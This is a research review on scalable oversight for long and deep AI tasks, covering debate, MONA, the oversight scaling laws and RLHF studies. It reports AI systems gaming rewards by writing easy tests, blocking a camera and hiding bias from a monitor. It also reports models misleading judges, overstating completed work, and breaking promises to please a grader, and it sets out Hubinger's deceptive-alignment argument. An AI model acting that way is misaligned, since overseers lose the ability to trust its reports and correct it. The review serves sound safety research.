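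Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When several similar models discussed a case, an outnumbered model gave up its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. An organisation that replaces the human judge with a panel of similar models to save human time may lose much of the benefit of debate.

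*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is one of the few studies to measure both accuracy and time. People judged AI answers, then critiques of those answers, then critiques of the critiques. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the AI system was right 46% of the time. People were right 53% of the time when they judged critiques and 56% when they judged critiques of critiques. On an English test, the time per task fell from 22 minutes to 15, even though people had more material to read. This suggests that critiques can make checking faster and more reliable, but 56% accuracy is still far too low to depend on.

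### What happens when the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models play four games against each other. Depending on the game, the overseer had to judge a debate, spot a backdoor in a program, identify the liar in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis. For each game, they fitted a curve relating a model's skill at that game to its general ability, using ratings like those of chess players.

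At a gap of 400 rating points, which corresponds to the stronger side winning about ten times out of eleven, they predict these success rates for the overseer:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% was the highest of the four games, as Elasky and colleagues note, but it is barely better than guessing. A judge who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other three games.

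The figures already include help from intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and so on. Each check is easier when the two models are closer in ability, but every check must succeed. If three checks each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

The experiment varied ability, not the amount of work, so it is mainly evidence about depth. Some of the results are encouraging. More capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot. However, the games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models tried to deceive only because a prompt told them to. The models are also well behind today's, so the general pattern matters more than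 the exact percentages.

### Training with a critic

A judge that does well in a test may do worse during training, when another model is learning to exploit its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and set the reward without seeing the correct ones. With no critic, the model being trained learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

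In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the possible gain. Lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point improvement, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training before performance gets worse.

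In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Short critiques save a reviewer's time, but an error that takes deep knowledge to see may need a long explanation.

The study used short problems with definite answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Debate is meant for harder cases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes one in which an agent completes an entire social science research project and even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly.

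### Correct parts and a wrong conclusion

Research of this kind can go wrong in a way that checking the parts doesn't reveal. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. It argues that the conclusion could be badly wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the work.

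They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The second half of the definition excludes tasks like deciding whether a photo contains a bus, which is fuzzy because it is difficult to write down exactly what makes the answer right, but which people do reliably. Deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one is also fuzzy, but people may get it wrong in the same direction, in which case asking more people would not help.

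Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Each paper may be correct and state its uncertainty fairly. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they could be misleading together.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case they provide no evidence and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, or fifty times as high. A reviewer who checks each paper separately will miss the mistake, which is in how the assessor combined them.

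This limits both decomposition and debate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a task is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but some parts will still need difficult judgements. They see putting the parts back together as a further problem. Debate usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions, where the conclusion must be true if all the steps are. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings, and existing methods don't account well for how those findings are linked.

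Prover-estimator debate partly achieves this, because the estimator gives a joint probability for all the parts and can allow for several being wrong together. But the theorem applies only when each part has a definite answer and the rule for combining the parts is known. In a safety assessment, people may disagree about the rule. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts it considers at once, since even ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

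Length and depth each make the other harder to oversee here. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a weakness, and a hundred papers form 4,950. Some dependencies may involve three or more papers and not show up when papers are compared in pairs. An overseer could ask an agent to select the few most important papers, but would have to trust the agent's judgement of which ones are important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research found. People could check these studies more easily and would have fewer links between them to miss.

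Bowkis and colleagues make an argument and don't measure how often such mistakes happen. To test oversight methods, they propose giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, including some where the pieces of evidence are related in complicated ways. Comparing the non-experts' answers with the experts' would show whether a method helps people both check each piece of evidence and combine the pieces correctly.

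## What long and hard tasks do to training

A reviewer who wrongly approves finished work lets one mistake through. In training, the approval also makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

Suppose a model earns one point whenever a reviewer approves its work. The reviewer rejects a share *d* of faulty work and, through false alarms, a share *f* of correct work. On average, correct work earns 1 − *f* points and faulty work earns 1 − *d*, so the advantage of getting it right is

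(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

With a detection rate (*d*) of 70% and a false alarm rate (*f*) of 10%, correct work earns 0.6 points more on average than work with a mistake. If the work gets longer and the detection rate halves to 35%, the advantage shrinks to 0.25, but training still favors correct work. If the reviewer can't tell a certain kind of mistake from correct work, *d* equals *f* for that mistake, and training does nothing to remove it. If the mistake makes the work look better, *d* is below *f*, and training makes the mistake more common.

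Random lapses of attention therefore do less harm in training than gaps in knowledge. But lapses on long work often aren't random. Reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gave the last file less attention than the first. If reviewers miss more errors in last files, a model trained on their reviews could learn to leave errors there.

Training also makes an earlier measurement of the detection rate misleading. If a reviewer recognises seven out of ten kinds of error and training removes those seven, the reviewer will find none of the errors that are left. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about automated safety research.

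When AI judges make mistakes, they tend to approve wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting right ones. Such approvals made up most of the judge's errors in four of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested.

Approval can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a separate trait that tended to accompany good actions also became more common during training. A model whose best work happens to sound confident might learn to sound confident as well as to do good work.

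### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

Developers can reward an AI system for its final result (outcome-based supervision) or for steps that a reviewer judges sound (process-based supervision). If an agent writes the software for an online shop, the developers could reward the outcome by running the software for a day and counting crashes and completed orders. They could instead reward the process by reading the code and the agent's reasons for it, then deciding the reward before anyone runs the code.

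The main argument for rewarding results is that nobody has to understand how the agent got them. Running a program exposes faults that people would miss by reading it. Outcome-based training can also find strategies that no person would have approved. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant.

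That worked because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A crash count is a weaker measure, since an agent can lower it by preventing crashes or by deleting their records. Rewarding the count causes the same trouble as paying the land-record clerks per entry. A final result is also a crude signal for a long task, because if an agent fails after 1,000 steps, the result doesn't show which step was at fault.

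Under process-based supervision, the agent gains nothing by faking the crash count, because the count doesn't affect its reward. But a reviewer has to read every step, which takes a lot of time when the task is long. The reviewer also has to know enough to judge the steps, which may be impossible when the task is deep. The agent may lose reward for a good step that the reviewer doesn't understand, or earn it for a bad step with a convincing explanation.

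Farquhar and colleagues argue that the danger remains even when developers reward both the steps and the result. The agent then learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, which may still come from cheating.

### Plans made of harmless steps

When a reward comes at the end of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning gives credit to the earlier steps that led to it. This teaches an agent to plan, but it can also teach the agent to cheat over several steps, none of which looks wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. At least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward, so no single step is enough.

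Their remedy, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It works like this:

1. The agent takes one step.
2. An overseer estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training rewards the step according to this estimate, plus any reward the step earns immediately.
4. The agent continues, but nothing that happens later changes the reward for the earlier step.

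Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

while MONA maximises

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here *r* is the reward for a step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In MONA, *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer's forecast replaces the later rewards, so an agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would earn reward only in a later step.

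### Writing easy tests and blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned up to one point, depending on how many of those tests it passed. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

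One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. An agent could write ten tests whose correct answers are all "yes", then submit code that always answers "yes". Each test is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Suppose honest code passes 80% of a thorough set of tests, and both that set and an easy one get the full 0.1 points for correctness. Ignoring some small penalties, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 points and the easy ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. The code's score comes later, so MONA credits both with 0.1 and gives the model no reason to prefer the easy tests.

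The results matched this reasoning. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better code using the same scores. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, so its starting behaviour was artificial. The experiment also had only two steps, so it tests what causes multi-step hacking, not how well MONA works on long tasks.

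A longer but much simpler experiment used a simulated grid of 16 squares, where an agent had up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole, and the task ended when it detected a box going in. The agent earned one point per box, so it could nearly double its score by blocking the camera with one of the two boxes, then pushing both into the hole. For MONA, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that did the task properly.

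Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the difference between the methods from data the original team had released, without repeating the full training. Heath then replaced the calculated approval with simple models that had learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating:

| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
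| MONA with calculated approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to cheat at it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back.

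### Why approval must be a forecast

The overseer could try to improve the forecast by watching the task run to its end. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring the cheating back. In their third experiment, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The model was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

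Each right decision earned one point and each wrong one lost a point. With these rules, a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's performance.

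But the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The copy picked up on the summary's tone and made decisions that scored well, so the summary earned approval. Using a better forecaster could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer that the score came from cheating.

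MONA therefore moves some of the difficulty from length to depth. The overseer must judge from one step whether it will help in the long run, but no longer has to notice a plan spread over hundreds of steps. In the month-long honesty project, the overseer would have to decide in the first week, before seeing any results, whether throwing out forty test questions is a good idea.

### What MONA gives up and what it misses

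MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it doesn't train for total reward. In the loan task, the researchers wanted that lower score. But an agent trained with MONA to look for new medicines could miss a good strategy that nobody understands in advance. AlphaGo's surprising move, for example, would have been hard to learn with MONA.

An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the ideal MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can be better at finding good actions, while the expert judges their long-term effects. MONA would find the best possible strategy if the overseer had perfect foresight, but no real overseer does.

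Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since they thought better monitoring was enough for those. They intended MONA for agents whose cheating people can no longer detect reliably.

Even then, MONA does not help with a mistake that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. The overseer has to catch this when scoring the code, because the trick doesn't depend on any later reward. The same problem arises when a chatbot flatters its user in a single reply, or when an agent writes the one-page proof in one step and the overseer misses its subtle gap.

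Making the steps smaller helps only up to a point. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, but even a single line of a proof may be too deep for the overseer to judge. For such steps, they suggest combining MONA with scalable oversight methods such as debate. An agent trained with MONA can still earn approval by misleading the overseer about what a step will achieve, so a more persuasive agent needs a better overseer.

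### Do long tasks produce long-term goals?

A larger worry about length is that training on long tasks might change what an AI system wants. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger gives an argument with four steps:

1. Companies have strong financial reasons to train AI systems on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a business. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so training rewards seeking them.
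2. To do these tasks well, a system has to act consistently towards long-term goals, so enough training will produce systems that have such goals.
3. Most systems with long-term goals would want to keep them, and so would pretend to share their developers' goals until training is over.
4. Once a system is pretending, it earns the same rewards whatever its real goals are, so training no longer corrects them.

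Hubinger had earlier estimated a 20–25% chance of a catastrophic problem from this source, higher than his estimates for the other two sources of misalignment on the list. In late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying, but thought it had barely appeared, because developers did little training on long-term goals in the real world.

The second step is the most disputable, because a system may be able to carry out a long task without having its distant result as a goal. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word fragment at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent could run a shop for a year even if its training rewarded each decision according to what an overseer expected that decision to achieve. The overseer would supply the long-term aim, and the agent would have no reason to protect an aim of its own.

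This reply shows that long tasks don't have to produce long-term goals, but companies may still choose training that produces them. A company has a reason to reward a year's profit if doing so produces a better shop manager than rewarding approved decisions. MONA also removes only an incentive, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could acquire a persistent character in some other way and pursue long-term plans that its training never encouraged.

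Long-term goals could even come from training on short tasks. Suppose an agent on a one-day task hides a program's error messages to make that day's results look good. The developers find out from customers a month later and train the agent not to do it. The agent might stop hiding errors, or it might learn to hide them well enough that nobody finds out within a month. In the second case, training on a one-day task has given the agent a goal that extends a month ahead.

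The MONA experiments can't settle this question, because the longest had only 50 moves on a grid. The growth of METR's time horizons is also indirect evidence, because an agent can spend the equivalent of a working week on a program and earn its reward from tests at the end without having any reason to seek money or influence.

### When persuasion earns the reward

Training on hard tasks can teach a model to mislead people, even when each task takes only one step. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small models that are now long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings.

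One task was to answer questions about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs. Wen and colleagues first watched people check programs and found that the checkers wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the answers and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs.

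| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, and people approved more of their work mainly because the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first row, the readers' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, although the training had changed only the model.

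The trained models invented better evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, and were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. The students tried as hard as before, spending 558 seconds per program after the models were trained and 540 before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

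The question-answering results partly reflect the length of the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read that much, but the readers had three, so they often had to rely on the model's choice of quotations. The programming results come closer to testing depth, because each student had ten minutes, a single program and the means to run it. But the students used most of that time, and the study can't show how many faults they would have found with an hour.

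Newer models have learned similar behaviour from automated judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw one model learn to convince a weaker judge that wrong mathematical answers were right. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) summarises two medical studies in which models were trained using checklists of what a good answer should contain. In one, judges using a checklist preferred the trained model, but judges without one rated its answers as less factually correct. In the other, a model could delay the most urgent instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and recover the lost points by adding more advice. Its answers became less appropriate after training, according to criteria that doctors had written and the training hadn't used. Neither study measured harm to patients.

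Better instructions to a judge may reduce the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten AI judges on wrong answers that came with plausible explanations. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The effect differed between judges, and the study did not train a model against them. A model trained that way might learn to write explanations that mislead the judges despite the new instructions.

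### Overselling on large, hard-to-check tasks

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that in everyday use, models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This pattern may have the same cause. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

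In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program from one method of running tasks concurrently to another. The model added new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't.

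A second model acting as a reviewer could often find such problems, but the first model's account of its own work sometimes misled it. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for. He estimates that instructions and reviews tailored to each of the worst problems solved about 80% of one and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents doing it had already used repeated reviews to decide what to work on.

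These observations mix length and depth, because Greenblatt gave the models large projects that were also hard to check. One sign that length matters is that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it neared the limit of the text it could handle at once, while Opus 4.6, which could handle five times as much, stopped later. Cheating was more common on very hard tasks that no program could score cleanly, which suggests that depth matters too, but it also seemed to increase with the amount of work the agents did.

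Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training, but says this is a guess. The models could also have failed to notice some of their mistakes. Greenblatt's observations are one user's impressions from unusually demanding work, so they can't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected something similar to persist on work where experts often disagree.

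### Models that follow the grader

A model could learn these habits one at a time, or it could learn the more general rule of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

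The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who insist on honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only with a certain tool, and each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

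| Stage of OpenAI's o3 training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports had a similar result. The later models also sided more with the grader in a broader set of 14 programming tests, where the documents described harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks. The models' behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between users and company leaders instead.

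The increase was clear in some of these tests and small or uncertain in others, and the researchers don't know why. The models came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later models had absorbed the documents better and concluded that this didn't explain the results.

They did not vary the length or depth of the tasks, but reward-seeking matters most when a task is too long or too deep for the reviewer to judge. If the grader can't tell good research from bad, a reward-seeking model can earn reward by producing whatever the grader will accept. Correcting the cases that reviewers catch may not help much, because the model can learn to avoid only those cases and keep producing whatever the grader will accept in all the others.
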